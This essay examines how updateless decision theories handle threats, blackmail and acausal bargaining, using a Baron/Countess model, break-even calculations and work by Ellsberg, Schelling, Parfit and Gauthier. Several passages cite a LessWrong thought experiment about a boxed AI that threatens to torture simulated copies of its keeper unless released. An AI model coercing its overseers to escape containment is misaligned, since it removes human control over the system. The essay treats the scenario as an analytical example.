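# Mistaken beliefs about updateless agents in threats and acausal bargaining

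## Why an updateless agent refuses threats, and what the argument assumes

A threat is a conditional plan to do something that harms both sides, and the threatener adopts it only to change what the target does. Some agents can predict one another, as two programs can when each has the other's source code. If a threatener predicts that its target will refuse, it has no reason to make the threat. An updateless agent can be such a target because it follows whichever plan looked best before it learned its situation, even when a threat has arrived and giving in would now harm it less. This protects the agent only if the threatener predicts the refusal, and the threatener may predict wrongly.

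The question of wrong predictions came up in 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this theory first appeared. The thread was about an imaginary AI, shut in a box, that threatens to create millions of conscious copies of its keeper and torture them unless the keeper lets it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, thought it obvious that one should ignore all blackmail but still accept trades that benefit both sides. He added that he did not know how to derive this rule, which depended on unfinished parts of timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT).

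Another participant then asked what to do about an AI that wrongly believed its target did not use TDT or UDT and had already started the torture, or one that was not quite certain its target used them and thought blackmail worth a try. The participant feared that if each side could misread the other, both might get stuck with a bad outcome, and suggested that perhaps a one-in-10,000 chance of acting on a more conventional theory would get them out.

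The reply to the question about mistakes gave ignoring the AI and retaliating spitefully as two possibilities. One participant supported retaliation and suggested adding some altruistic punishment (punishing a wrongdoer at a loss to oneself) to the theories. Others objected that this was unnecessary, because a timeless theory should already favour punishment if and only if it is the right act. That is correct but incomplete, because which act is right depends on the payoffs and on what each side believes, and nobody in the exchange specified those.

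### Choosing acts and choosing policies

TDT and UDT began as alternatives to causal decision theory (CDT), under which an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, given what it now knows. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) retells. A being with a flawless record of predicting people offers someone two boxes. Box A visibly holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if the being predicted that the chooser would take only B, and nothing if it predicted the chooser would take both. By the time of the choice, the million is either in the box or not. A CDT agent reasons that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more either way, so it takes both and gets $1,000, while people who take only B get $1 million.

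A day earlier, before the being made its prediction, the same CDT agent would bind itself to take only box B if it could. Binding itself would cause the being to fill the box, and a CDT agent chooses actions for their causal effects. Yudkowsky also argues that, on a large class of problems, a CDT agent that could modify itself would choose to imitate a TDT agent.

The CDT agent here wishes for a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does for each thing it might observe. One example is "Take only box B whenever a reliable predictor offers both." An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best from its prior (its beliefs before it observed anything) and follows it, even after it learns that doing so will leave it worse off. It doesn't have to bind itself in advance because it never reconsiders the policy in light of what it observes.

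Wei Dai proposed this way of choosing in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), and one of his examples, counterfactual mugging, shows how strange the results can be. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the coin comes up heads, an agent that updates on this has nothing to gain by paying, so it keeps its money. Dai's agent pays, because it compares policies from before the toss. If it starts with $100, a policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Dai adds the condition that choosing to pay must make the favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. With these amounts, an increase of one percentage point is enough to break even, but if the prediction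 did not depend on the agent at all, the agent would have no reason to pay.

In TDT, UDT and functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that someone runs or predicts that procedure. The theories differ mostly in what the agent does with its observations. Yudkowsky's TDT adds the agent's own computation to a diagram of causes and effects, and the agent still updates on what it sees before it chooses. In Dai's UDT, the agent chooses without updating. FDT is a later, more general formulation by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and people often use its name for the whole family. The 2010 thread did not distinguish TDT from UDT, but updating matters for threats. A target that takes the threat's arrival as given no longer considers the possibilities in which its refusal would have prevented the threat, and the case for refusing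 depends entirely on those possibilities.

In acausal bargaining, each side responds to its prediction of the other's policy, so neither needs a message or any causal contact. For example, two agents might live in separate universes. One values only time but has plenty of space and little time, while the other values only space but has plenty of time and little space. Each could help the other a great deal while giving up little that it values. If each can work out that the other will help exactly when it expects help in return, both do better by helping. Threats can work the same way. An agent faces a threat, even if nobody sent one, when it works out that someone, somewhere, would punish it for not complying.

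### The Baron and the Countess

*The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post, uses a story to set out a model of Yudkowsky's. Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude have had an affair, and the Baron considers demanding money for his silence. Disclosure would lower each one's utility (a measure of how much an agent values an outcome) by 100 units. If the Countess pays, she loses 10 units and the Baron gains 10.

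| What happens | Baron | Countess |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and she pays | 10 | −10 |
| Threat, she refuses, and he discloses | −100 | −100 |

In the original analysis, the Countess pays the Baron. He has four tactics, since he can respond to payment with silence or disclosure, and to refusal likewise. For each tactic, he works out what she would do if she took it as settled. She would keep her money if he were going to stay silent whatever she did, disclose whatever she did, or disclose only if she paid. She would pay only if he were going to disclose when she refused and stay silent when she paid, so he adopts that tactic and collects his 10 units. Since she pays, he never has to disclose anything. *The Blackmail Equation* notes that he could also threaten to sell his children and burn down his palace, and be no worse off.

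For this to work, the Baron must be able to commit himself, and the Countess must believe that he has. Once she has refused, he loses 100 by disclosing and nothing by staying silent, so if he decided afresh at that point, he would keep quiet. The model also requires the Countess to treat his decision as a fact she cannot influence. A commenter on the post asked what stops her from having committed never to respond to blackmail.

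If refusing is an updateless Countess's best policy, she has in effect committed to refusing. Suppose the Baron predicts her policy perfectly before he decides whether to threaten her.

1. If her policy is to pay, a threat earns him 10 and silence earns him 0. He threatens, and she ends with −10.
2. If her policy is to refuse, a threat costs him 100 and silence costs him nothing. He leaves her alone, and she ends with 0.
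3. From her prior, then, refusing is worth 0 and paying is worth −10. She refuses.

The loss of 100 does not appear in her comparison because, under perfect prediction, she is never threatened if her policy is to refuse. A CDT Countess compares acts instead of policies. Once she has received the Baron's demand, she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she pays. The Baron sends the demand because he foresees this. One participant in the 2010 thread made the same point about the boxed AI, arguing that a keeper who always presses the reset button when threatened will never be threatened, because an AI that knows him well enough to simulate him also knows that the threat is pointless.

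The Baron's extravagant threats also look less clever against someone who refuses. He lost nothing by making them because she paid, so he never had to carry them out. If his target refuses, he must carry out every horror he has promised and bear the full loss. Even with the modest threat, payment has to be ten times as likely as refusal before threatening is worth as much to him as staying silent.

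In this argument, the Baron responds to the Countess's policy, whereas in the original model she responded to his tactic. This gives her the advantage he had before, and it is far from obvious which of them gets it when both are updateless.

### Threats, trades and warnings

The rule against paying needs a way to distinguish threats from trades, because a baker also proposes to withhold something unless he gets money. A Countess who refused him on principle would get no bread.

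The usual way to distinguish blackmail from trade is to compare the target's options with a baseline, which is what would have happened if the other party had not tried to influence the target. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, another LessWrong post, calls this baseline the "default". Blackmail leaves the target with two options that are both worse for them than the baseline, while a trade offers them something better than it. The Baron's scheme is blackmail by this test, since the baseline gives the Countess 0 and he leaves her to choose between −10 and −100.

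A warning, by contrast, describes something the speaker will do anyway. In a changed version of the story, a newspaper will pay the Baron enough for his letters that disclosure would leave him 5 units better off. He might say exactly the same words to the Countess as before, but he would now publish even if she had no money. The baseline is therefore disclosure, with payoffs of 5 for him and −100 for her. If she offers him 10 units to keep quiet and he accepts, he gains 5 and she gains 90 compared with that baseline. An updateless Countess who knows all this pays, because he publishes every time if her policy is to refuse.

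The participant who raised the question of mistakes in 2010 made the same distinction. Suppose an AI creates a billion beings, starts torturing them, and then offers to stop if the target gives it something in return. If it started torturing them in order to make this demand, the target should refuse. If it started because it enjoys torture, stopping is a real concession and the target should accept. The reply was that applying this test could require knowing about the arbitrarily distant past. An AI might have decided a billion years ago to enjoy something in order to have better blackmail material. Its preferences today would match those of an AI that never had that motive, so the target would need to know how the AI acquired them.

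*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* raises a more basic problem with baselines. By the time a target is considering a demand, the default has not happened and cannot happen, so we need a reason to treat it as more relevant than anything else that has not happened. Without one, refraining from harm looks just like doing good, and a neighbour who has not blown up your car has done you a favour. The post hypothesizes that the mind works out, by means it does not understand, that it should not cooperate, and that "blackmail" is the name for how this conclusion feels from the inside. If so, the rule "don't respond to blackmail" leaves most of the problem unsolved, because recognizing blackmail already requires working out that one should not cooperate.

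Commenters on the post suggested fixes. One pointed out that a man who will pull a drowning child from a pond only for $1,000 seems to be blackmailing someone, even though the child drowns if he does nothing. This suggests basing the baseline on what people expect of one another, but expectations can conflict. When firefighters strike, for example, the city and the union can each accuse the other of endangering the public. Another commenter proposed defining the baseline as what the other party would do if it did not think the target could respond to incentives. The objection was that nobody has said what such a target does respond to, and that a random number generator would fit the description.

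A better suggestion in the same discussion is to set the baseline aside and consider what each policy encourages. Paying blackmailers encourages them to look for damaging secrets, while buying from traders encourages them to stock useful goods. The target wants threateners to choose someone else but wants traders to come to her. This test suits an updateless agent, which judges its policies partly by how they affect others' behaviour, and it handles the newspaper case correctly. It works less well for haggling. A seller who would profit at any price above 15 might publicly bind himself to accept nothing under 20. The buyer would rather he had not bound himself, and he did it only to put pressure on her, yet she still wants him to bring her his goods. Whether he has threatened her seems to depend on what price would have been fair, and honest people disagree about that.

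### Where the argument can fail

The Countess gets her payoff of 0 only if the Baron reads her policy correctly. If he mistakes her for someone who would pay, he threatens, she refuses, he discloses, and both get the worst outcome in the table. *The Blackmail Equation* rules this out by assuming that the two players exchange source code and that each correctly computes what the other will do. The post acknowledges that the same two programs do not perform well against agents in general and may fall into infinite loops.

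The argument assumes that the Baron predicts correctly and acts on his prediction. Refusal does not deter a Baron who threatens everyone, out of malice or faulty reasoning, and who discloses whenever anyone refuses. If the Countess knows that the Baron is like this, she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so paying looks like the best policy from her prior.

Usually she will not know. Suppose she thinks a fraction *q* of Barons are unresponsive in this way and the rest predict her perfectly. If her policy is to refuse, only the unresponsive Barons threaten her, and she loses 100*q* on average. If her policy is to pay, every Baron threatens her and she loses 10. Refusing is better only if *q* is below one in ten, so being updateless does not by itself commit an agent to refusing every threat. The agent refuses when refusal looks best from its prior, and two updateless agents with different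 priors can disagree about the same threat.

If the Countess can tell the two kinds of Baron apart and pays only the unresponsive ones, a calculating Baron has a reason to make himself unresponsive. The commenter who asked about her commitments saw this problem and proposed that she give in only to blackmailers who would have threatened even a committed refuser, and only if nobody deliberately made them that way. She would then have to find out how a blackmailer came to be unresponsive, which is no easier here than in the case of the sadistic AI.

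Each side must also know the other's payoffs. Suppose the newspaper has made its offer but the Countess has not heard about it. She believes the Baron would lose 100 by disclosing, so she mistakes his fair offer for blackmail and refuses. He publishes, and she loses 100 when she could have lost 10. If she instead believes in a newspaper offer that does not exist, she will pay a Baron who was bluffing about his motives, and a Baron who can predict this mistake will exploit it. The Baron can also be wrong about her payoffs. If she would lose only 5 from disclosure but he thinks she would lose 100, he will expect even a CDT Countess to pay him 10, and she will refuse even without updateless reasoning.

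## Is a threat worth trying when the target may be updateless?

Suppose the Baron cannot read the Countess's policy. He suspects she is an updateless agent who refuses every threat, but he isn't certain, and he has one chance to send his demand. The uncertain AI in the 2010 thread was in the same position.

Let *g* be what the threatener gains if the target pays, *c* what he loses by carrying the threat out, and *p* the probability that the target pays. Assume for now that he always carries out the threat after a refusal, and that making it costs him nothing in itself. On average, a threat is then worth

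*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

Silence is worth 0, so he should threaten only if this amount is positive, which means

*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which threatening and staying silent are worth the same to him.

The Baron gains 10 if the Countess pays and loses 100 if he discloses, so he breaks even if the probability that she pays is 100/110, or about 91%. Even if he is 90% sure that she will pay, he should leave her alone, because he would expect to gain 9 from the chance of payment and lose 10 from the chance of refusal.

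Now suppose that a stranger has got hold of the letters. He also wants 10 units, but he would lose only 0.1 by disclosing them, in postage and effort. His break-even probability is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. Say he is 98% sure that the Countess refuses all threats, and thinks that otherwise she will certainly pay, so *p* is 2%. He expects 0.2 from payment and a loss of 0.098 from refusal, which leaves him about 0.1 ahead. So he sends the demand, although he is nearly certain that she will refuse.

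The table below gives the figures for a threatener who stands to gain 10. The last column assumes that every target who is not a committed refuser gives in.

| Cost of carrying out the threat | Break-even probability of payment | The threat is worth making if his credence in a refuser is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

A small doubt therefore makes a threat worth trying for the stranger but not for the Baron. The doubt must exceed the break-even probability, which depends on how the loss from a failed threat compares with the prize. The boxed AI of 2010 is like the stranger if torturing its copies takes only some computing time and the prize is its freedom. If its keeper would respond by pressing the reset button, the AI has much more to lose, and a small doubt may not be enough.

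*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay on how to make extortion less attractive, uses the ratio *g*/*c* for the same purpose. In its example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000, so her ratio is 2 and her break-even probability is one in three. If the button cost her $5,000, the ratio would be 0.2 and she would have to be more than 83% sure of payment. The essay's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if the ratio is above 1, meaning the threat would be worth making at even odds. That is a reasonable guide when the threatener has no idea what the target will do, but a threatener who has some idea should use that instead of assuming even odds.

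### What the target's decision theory changes

The stranger's 2% came from two separate judgements, one about what sort of agent the Countess is and one about what each sort of agent does. Let *u* be his credence (his degree of belief) that she is updateless. Let *a* be the probability that she pays if she is updateless, and *b* the probability that she pays if she is not. Then

*p* = *ua* + (1 − *u*)*b*.

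The table set *a* to 0 and *b* to 1, but neither value is safe to assume. An updateless Countess pays if she thinks more than one Baron in ten is unresponsive, so *a* can be well above 0. And *b* can be below 1 for ordinary reasons. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), a classic work on bargaining and deterrence, lists several. The threatener may have misjudged the target's payoffs or failed to communicate the threat. The target may already be committed to another course or be unable to comply. A CDT target will also refuse if she believes the threatener is a CDT agent who cannot bind himself.

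These possibilities matter a lot to the Baron. Suppose updateless targets never pay. If 90% of ordinary targets pay, his threat is not worth making even if he is certain that the Countess is not updateless, because 90% is below his break-even probability. If 95% of ordinary targets pay, the threat is worth making only if his credence that she is updateless is below about 4%. The possibilities matter much less to the stranger. Even if only half of ordinary targets pay, he should threaten unless he is at least about 98% sure that he faces an updateless refuser.

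The target's decision theory has no further effect on the calculation. An updateless target who pays 30% of the time is worth the same to a threatener as a CDT target who pays 30% of the time, or as one who would always pay but can be reached only 30% of the time. Learning that the Countess is updateless helps the Baron only if it changes his estimate of what she will do.

### The target's threshold

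To estimate *b*, the threatener has to see the choice as an ordinary target would. Daniel Ellsberg analysed this side of the problem in a 1959 lecture, reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). In his model, the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. His example was a New York bank teller. A woman handed the teller a note threatening to throw acid in his face, with a glass of colourless liquid on the ledge to support the threat, and he gave her $3,420.

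*Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, by the mathematician Bill Casselman, reconstructs the calculation from the lectures. In its example, the victim loses 20 by complying, 100 by resisting if the threatener punishes him, and nothing by resisting if she does not. Resisting is therefore worse than complying if the probability of punishment is above 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. The Countess loses 10 by paying and 100 from disclosure, so her critical risk is one in ten.

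The critical risk is easy to confuse with the break-even probability. The target compares the critical risk with her estimate of the probability that she will be punished, while the threatener compares the break-even probability with his estimate of the probability that she will pay. Assuming the Countess reasons as Ellsberg's victim does, the Baron's threat is worth making only if he is more than 91% sure that she puts the chance of disclosure above 10%.

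Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener, which makes it implausible that he will do it. Ellsberg described four ways to make it plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or seem irrational (or actually be irrational, as Hitler was). All four raise the victim's estimate of the chance of punishment. They don't sway a target who refuses regardless of that chance, and a threatener who has bound himself must then suffer the full harm of carrying out his threat. Real irrationality is a partial exception, because an updateless target may have a policy of giving in to people whom refusal could never have deterred.

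The threatener can also ask for less. If Alice asked Bob for $10 instead of $1,000, his critical risk would fall from one in ten to one in a thousand, and he might well pay. If she asked for $9,000, it would rise to nine in ten. But a smaller demand lowers *g* and so raises her break-even probability. The Baron, whose costs are high, therefore has reason to ask for more. If he asks for 50, he needs to be only two-thirds sure of payment, but the Countess's critical risk rises to one in two. An updateless Countess also becomes harder to coerce, since refusal is now her better policy unless at least half of all Barons are unresponsive.

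The break-even formula does not include the harm to the target, which matters only because it makes her more likely to pay. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* suggests that extortion works well only if the threat harms the target more than the threatener, though it also says there seems to be no fundamental obstacle otherwise. In his lecture notes on deterrence, *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) rejects the idea that a credible threat must hurt the opponent more than the threatener. The Baron's case supports him. Disclosure would harm the Baron and the Countess equally, but she pays if he has bound himself to carry out the threat and she takes that as settled.

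### Bluffs, partial threats and lotteries

In the cases so far, the threatener has had to carry out his threat if the target refused. *Extortion and trade negotiations* sets out the more usual order of events as a tree of moves. The threatener first makes a threat or does nothing. If he makes a threat, the target surrenders or resists. If the target resists, the threatener can carry out the threat or drop it. With a true threat, he is better off dropping it at that point.

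If the Baron can withdraw a threat without losing anything, *c* is 0 and any chance of payment makes the threat worth trying. But the ability to withdraw also lowers *p*, because a CDT Countess who knows that he will back down has no reason to pay. His bluff works only to the extent that she wrongly believes he is bound to carry out the threat. If he does lose something when a bluff fails, such as the ability to make believable threats later, that loss replaces *c* in the formula.

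The Baron can also choose a threat between bluffing and certain disclosure, one he will carry out with some probability, which Schelling writes as π. His expected loss after a refusal is then π*c* instead of *c*. The Countess's critical risk is one in ten, so if she is a CDT agent, a π slightly above 0.1 is enough to make her comply. This reduces his expected loss after a refusal from 100 to about 10 and his break-even probability from 91% to about 50%.

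Suppose he thinks there is a 20% chance that the Countess will refuse any threat. If he commits himself to certain disclosure, he expects to gain 8 from payment and lose 20 from refusal, a net loss of 12, so he should not make the threat. If he commits himself to a one-in-ten chance of disclosure, he still expects to gain 8 from payment but lose only 2 from refusal, a net gain of 6. By Schelling's analysis, any π between 0.1 and 0.4 would be worthwhile for him, and the smallest effective one is the best.

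Instead of threatening a chance of full disclosure, the Baron can threaten to disclose part of the secret, such as one of ten equally damaging letters. Schelling shows that in this model it makes no difference whether π is the chance of the full penalty or the fraction of it that the threatener is certain to impose. A lottery always reduces both sides' expected losses in the same proportion, though, and a smaller penalty may not. The Baron's extravagant threats are therefore a mistake if he has any doubt that he will be paid. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, state more generally that the risk of error obliges a strategist to use the smallest threat that achieves its purpose.

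The Baron cannot get this benefit by announcing that he *may* disclose the letters. If the final decision remains his, the Countess will expect him to decide against it. He has to choose the odds of disclosure but leave the outcome outside his control, perhaps by giving the letters to a friend who is indiscreet about one time in ten. Schelling thought limited war between great powers worked like this, since neither side could be sure of keeping it limited. If a country threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and wrongly expects its enemy to yield, it still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war. That is much better than certain war, but the risk can still be serious. Dixit and colleagues conclude from their own model that the risks in 1962 were frighteningly high.

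Handing over control also creates a risk that the threat will be carried out even if the target is willing to pay. The indiscreet friend may talk before the Countess has had time to pay, or after she has paid. Schelling gives the example of a driver who speeds up until both he and an armed hitchhiker are in danger, to make the hitchhiker throw away his gun. The car may crash before the hitchhiker understands what the driver wants. With the Baron's payoffs, if the chance of accidental disclosure is above one in eleven, a threat is not worth making even against someone who is certain to pay. Any mechanism that makes a commitment automatic carries the same risk. Slantchev notes that a warning system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes respond to innocent events, such as a stray satellite falling into the atmosphere.

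Schelling's calculation treats the chance of meeting an immovable target as independent of the size of the threat. He compares such targets to burglars who steal for fun rather than money, whom no available penalty will deter. He calls the assumption somewhat special, and for updateless targets it is not quite right. Suppose the Countess would prevent some threats by adopting a policy of refusal. If refusing a threat always leads to disclosure, the policy is better than paying only if it prevents more than nine threats in ten. If refusing carries only an 11% chance of disclosure, she loses 11 on average by refusing a threat and 10 by paying, so the policy need only prevent more than one threat in eleven. The smallest threat that moves a CDT target is therefore the easiest for an updateless target to justify refusing. To move her too, the Baron must make a larger threat, which brings back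 the expected losses he was trying to avoid.

### When the target foresees the calculation

A Countess who understands all this can try to make a threatener less confident that she will pay. This is easy with the Baron, because he needs to be 91% sure of payment for the threat to be worthwhile. A suspicion that she refuses one time in eight is more than enough to deter him, so she doesn't have to convince him that she always refuses.

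To deter the stranger, she has to bring his estimate of the chance that she will pay below 1%. He acts on that estimate, so he may threaten her even if she would never pay. Telling him that she would refuse is not much use, since targets who would pay have every reason to say the same thing. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a companion essay to the one with Alice and Bob, argues more generally that agents want to appear unyielding whatever their real policy, so a rational observer should update only on how strong their signals are. She could give a stronger signal by announcing her policy in public, so that she would lose face by paying. But if this raises the stranger's credence that she is a refuser from 90% to 98%, he still sees a 2% chance of payment and threatens her.

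The target may find it easier to change what the threatener stands to gain or lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500, and her break-even probability rises from 33% to 71%. Bob could also hold wealth that Alice cannot take. The companion essay's example is a PhD, which she might be able to annul but could not make him hand over.

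Penalties for making a threat at all are more powerful than penalties for carrying one out. In *The Blackmail Equation*, the Countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, intervenes on her behalf by promising to shoot the Baron if he blackmails her. Let *f* be what a threatener loses by making the threat, whether or not the target pays. The threat is then worth making only if

*p* > (*c* + *f*) / (*g* + *c*).

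For the stranger, a penalty of 5 raises the break-even probability of payment from 1% to just over 50%. A penalty of 10 equals everything he hoped to gain, so the threat is not worth making even if payment is certain. Laws against extortion have a similar effect, and they don't require each target to prove that she would refuse. These penalties deter the stranger only if he expects the law or the Archduke to catch him.

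Without such a penalty, the Countess may foresee that the stranger will threaten her whatever her policy is. A policy of refusing would then not prevent this threat, so she needs some other reason to refuse once it arrives.

### The updateless threatener

The argument so far lets the threatener reason from his present credence. He looks at the Countess, concludes that she has a 2% chance of paying, and asks what a threat is worth. One might object that an updateless threatener should instead ask, from his prior, what he would gain from a policy of threatening whenever he has such a credence.

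The objection is right about how the stranger should choose, but he will often arrive at the same act. Suppose his evidence is equally likely to leave him with a 2% or a 0.5% chance of payment. A threat gains him about 0.1 at 2% and loses him about 0.05 at 0.5%. Threatening only at 2% is therefore worth about 0.05 on average, while threatening in both cases is worth about half that. So the best policy from his prior is to threaten exactly when his credence in payment is above the break-even probability. This holds whenever his policy doesn't affect how the targets behave, since he can then maximize his average by doing the best thing in each situation.

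If the targets respond to the Baron's policy, *p* is no longer a fixed fact for him to estimate. If he threatens only when payment looks likely, every target has a reason to look unlikely to pay. If he threatens everyone and always discloses after a refusal, targets have no such reason, and more of them may be frightened into paying. Suppose he now thinks payment is 50% likely, but would think it 95% likely if targets knew he followed this reckless policy. At 50% he should stay silent, but at 95% the reckless policy is worth 4.5 units per encounter. An updateless Baron might therefore make threats that a CDT Baron would not, provided that the targets adjust to him rather than the other way around. *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious answer to who adjusts to whom, even when both sides can simulate each other perfectly.

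The same essay also gives an updateless agent a reason never to threaten. Before it learned its situation, the agent might have been as likely to receive threats as to make them. If other agents reason as it does, choosing a policy of extortion makes it more likely that they have chosen one too. If they all do, the agent loses as much in payments as a target as it gains as a threatener, and every refusal is a pure loss.

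When threats are easy to make and usually fail, this argument needs very little correlation between the agents' choices. The stranger makes about 0.1 from each threat. Suppose he would lose 100 if his own secrets were disclosed, and he refuses threats himself. He should then give up extortion if his policy makes others a tenth of a percentage point more likely to threaten him. If he pays when threatened, one percentage point is enough. But when the target is certain to pay 10, the threatener gains as much as he would lose in her place, so the correlation would have to be almost perfect to dissuade him. The argument also requires that some correlation exist, and a stranger who knew from the beginning that he would never have a secret worth keeping has nothing to fear from others who reason as he does.

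## What to do once a mistaken threat has been made

Two people live on a desert island, and each can see exactly how the other is disposed to act. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats. By repeatedly threatening to blow up the island, he makes the other man his slave. The slave's only way out is to become someone who always ignores threats. He does, the bomber sees this, and the threats stop. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber demands a coconut and threatens to kill them both if he doesn't get it. What should the other man do?

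The philosopher Derek Parfit calls this case Your Fatal Threat in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, and he published an earlier version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The bomber would know that his threat was useless if he stopped to think, but having made it he will carry it out. He differs from the stranger with the Countess's letters, who was gambling on a doubt about his target. Parfit thinks the target should hand over the coconut, since it would be irrational to ignore the threat now even though it was rational to become a threat-ignorer.

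### Gauthier on useful dispositions

Parfit aimed the case at the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that it is rational to keep agreements even when breaking them would benefit the agent more. Gauthier reasoned that if other people can tell that someone would cheat them, they leave him out of beneficial agreements, so it is in his interest to be trustworthy. He then claimed that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interest, even if the act itself leaves him worse off. A disposition to ignore threats can also be in the agent's interest, so the claim applies to the man on the island.

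Parfit distinguishes three versions of it.

- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better.
- (B) It is rational to act on a disposition if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.
- (C) It is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it is making our lives go better now.

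Under (A), the target should ignore the bomber and die. Gauthier accepted this at first, but later moved to (B) so that nobody would have to stick to a disposition they knew had failed. Once he faces the fatal threat, the target knows that becoming a threat-ignorer did not make his life go better, so under (B) he may give up the coconut.

Parfit then supposes that the disposition saved the target's life some time ago, because without it he would have obeyed an order that would have killed him. Acquiring it was therefore a net gain, even if it kills him today. Since death might seem no great loss to a man who would otherwise be a slave, Parfit adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, so the target will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Under (B) he should still refuse and die, because the disposition once saved his life.

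Version (C) avoids this result, since the disposition is now plainly disastrous. But if Gauthier adopts (C), he has to give up his conclusion about agreements. Being trustworthy helps someone while he is negotiating. Once the other side has done its part, he would sometimes do better to lose the trait just long enough to break his promise in secret, and under (C) he could rationally do so.

Parfit thinks even (C) counts too many acts as rational because they come from useful dispositions. In a case he takes from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now pointless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit therefore changes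 the case so that the robber watches the man take the drug, and seeing this is enough to convince the robber. Burning the manuscripts now achieves nothing, but (C) still counts it as rational because it comes from a disposition that is benefiting the man at that moment.

An obvious response to the island case is that the target should have chosen a less crude disposition, to ignore threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. Parfit quotes Gauthier's reply that the target may reasonably have believed that any qualification would make the disposition less valuable beforehand. This exception would make it worthless, since the bomber only threatens disasters. Parfit accepts Gauthier's point and adds to the story that no qualified disposition would have worked as well.

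In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdraws his earlier defence of carrying out a threat of nuclear retaliation after deterrence has failed. His reason is that threats and promises differ in what they have achieved by the time they must be carried out. Suppose a farmer promises to help with his neighbour's harvest if the neighbour first helps with his. By the time he has to keep the promise, it has already brought him that help. A threat has to be carried out only when it has failed, so by then the threatener knows that he would have done better not to make it. A refuser is in the same position, because she only has to refuse people whom her policy did not deter.

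Gauthier then considers policies, which lets him restore some of what he gave up. Suppose a firm has a policy of retaliating against every competitor who cuts prices. He thinks it should retaliate even on an occasion when doing so loses money, as long as it is still better off than if it had never had the policy. He makes an exception for "apocalyptic" threats, where the threatener would lose more by carrying out the threat than the whole policy could ever gain. He also remarks that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resisting threats, but he doesn't work this out.

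Under his test, the Countess should refuse the Baron's mistaken threat if her policy of refusing has already spared her twenty demands of 10 each, because she loses 100 by refusing but is still 100 ahead. If the policy has spared her only five demands and she expects no more, she should pay. The test is close to (B), and the rescue party is a problem for both.

An updateless Countess refuses the Baron's mistaken threat if refusing looked best from her prior, even when it is the first threat she has ever received, because she doesn't consider what her policy has gained or lost her so far. In this respect she is closest to (A), the version Gauthier abandoned. The main difference is that her policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, so she doesn't have to choose between ignoring every threat and ignoring none.

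### Tom, Joe and the exception for accidents

In 2010 the philosopher Richard Chappell retold Parfit's story on LessWrong, where many people held that people should act on whatever dispositions they would wish to have. In his version, Tom straps on a bomb and tells his neighbour Joe to shine his shoes or die with him. Joe shines them, and later takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats, and others can see that it has. The next day Tom sees the change and leaves him alone, but then he has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb goes off. Joe's decision to ignore this threat seemed to Chappell as foolish as Tom's mistake in making it.

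Some readers doubted that Joe had a last decision to make, since the pill had already determined what he would do. More generally, they argued that acts always come from dispositions, so anyone who would give in after a glitch must have been disposed to do so all along, and Tom would have seen it. Parfit answers the first point by saying that if Joe would have done better to shine the shoes, the strength of his disposition may excuse his act but doesn't make it rational. The second point is harder to answer, because if Tom can see everything about Joe, then Joe cannot be a strict refuser before the glitch and give in after it, unless his disposition already provides for glitches.

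One reader suggested that Joe had picked the wrong disposition, and that it would have been better to ignore all threats except those caused by clearly accidental glitches. The reader added that this disposition would not encourage such glitches.

Another reader thought game theory solved the whole problem. Tom and Joe would reach a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts at random with certain odds and neither can do better by changing only its own odds. The reader gave no payoffs, but we can try the idea on the Baron and the Countess. They have an equilibrium in which he never threatens her and she would refuse a threat at random, at least one time in eleven.

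This equilibrium depends on the Baron never threatening by mistake. Suppose there is a small chance that he threatens her, and she treats that chance as fixed. Whenever the threat comes, she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so she does best to pay every time. But if she always pays, he should always threaten. Tom's glitch introduces this kind of chance. When mistaken threats are possible, refusing is worthwhile only if the target's policy affects how many threats she receives. An equilibrium in which each side takes the other's behaviour as given leaves out that effect.

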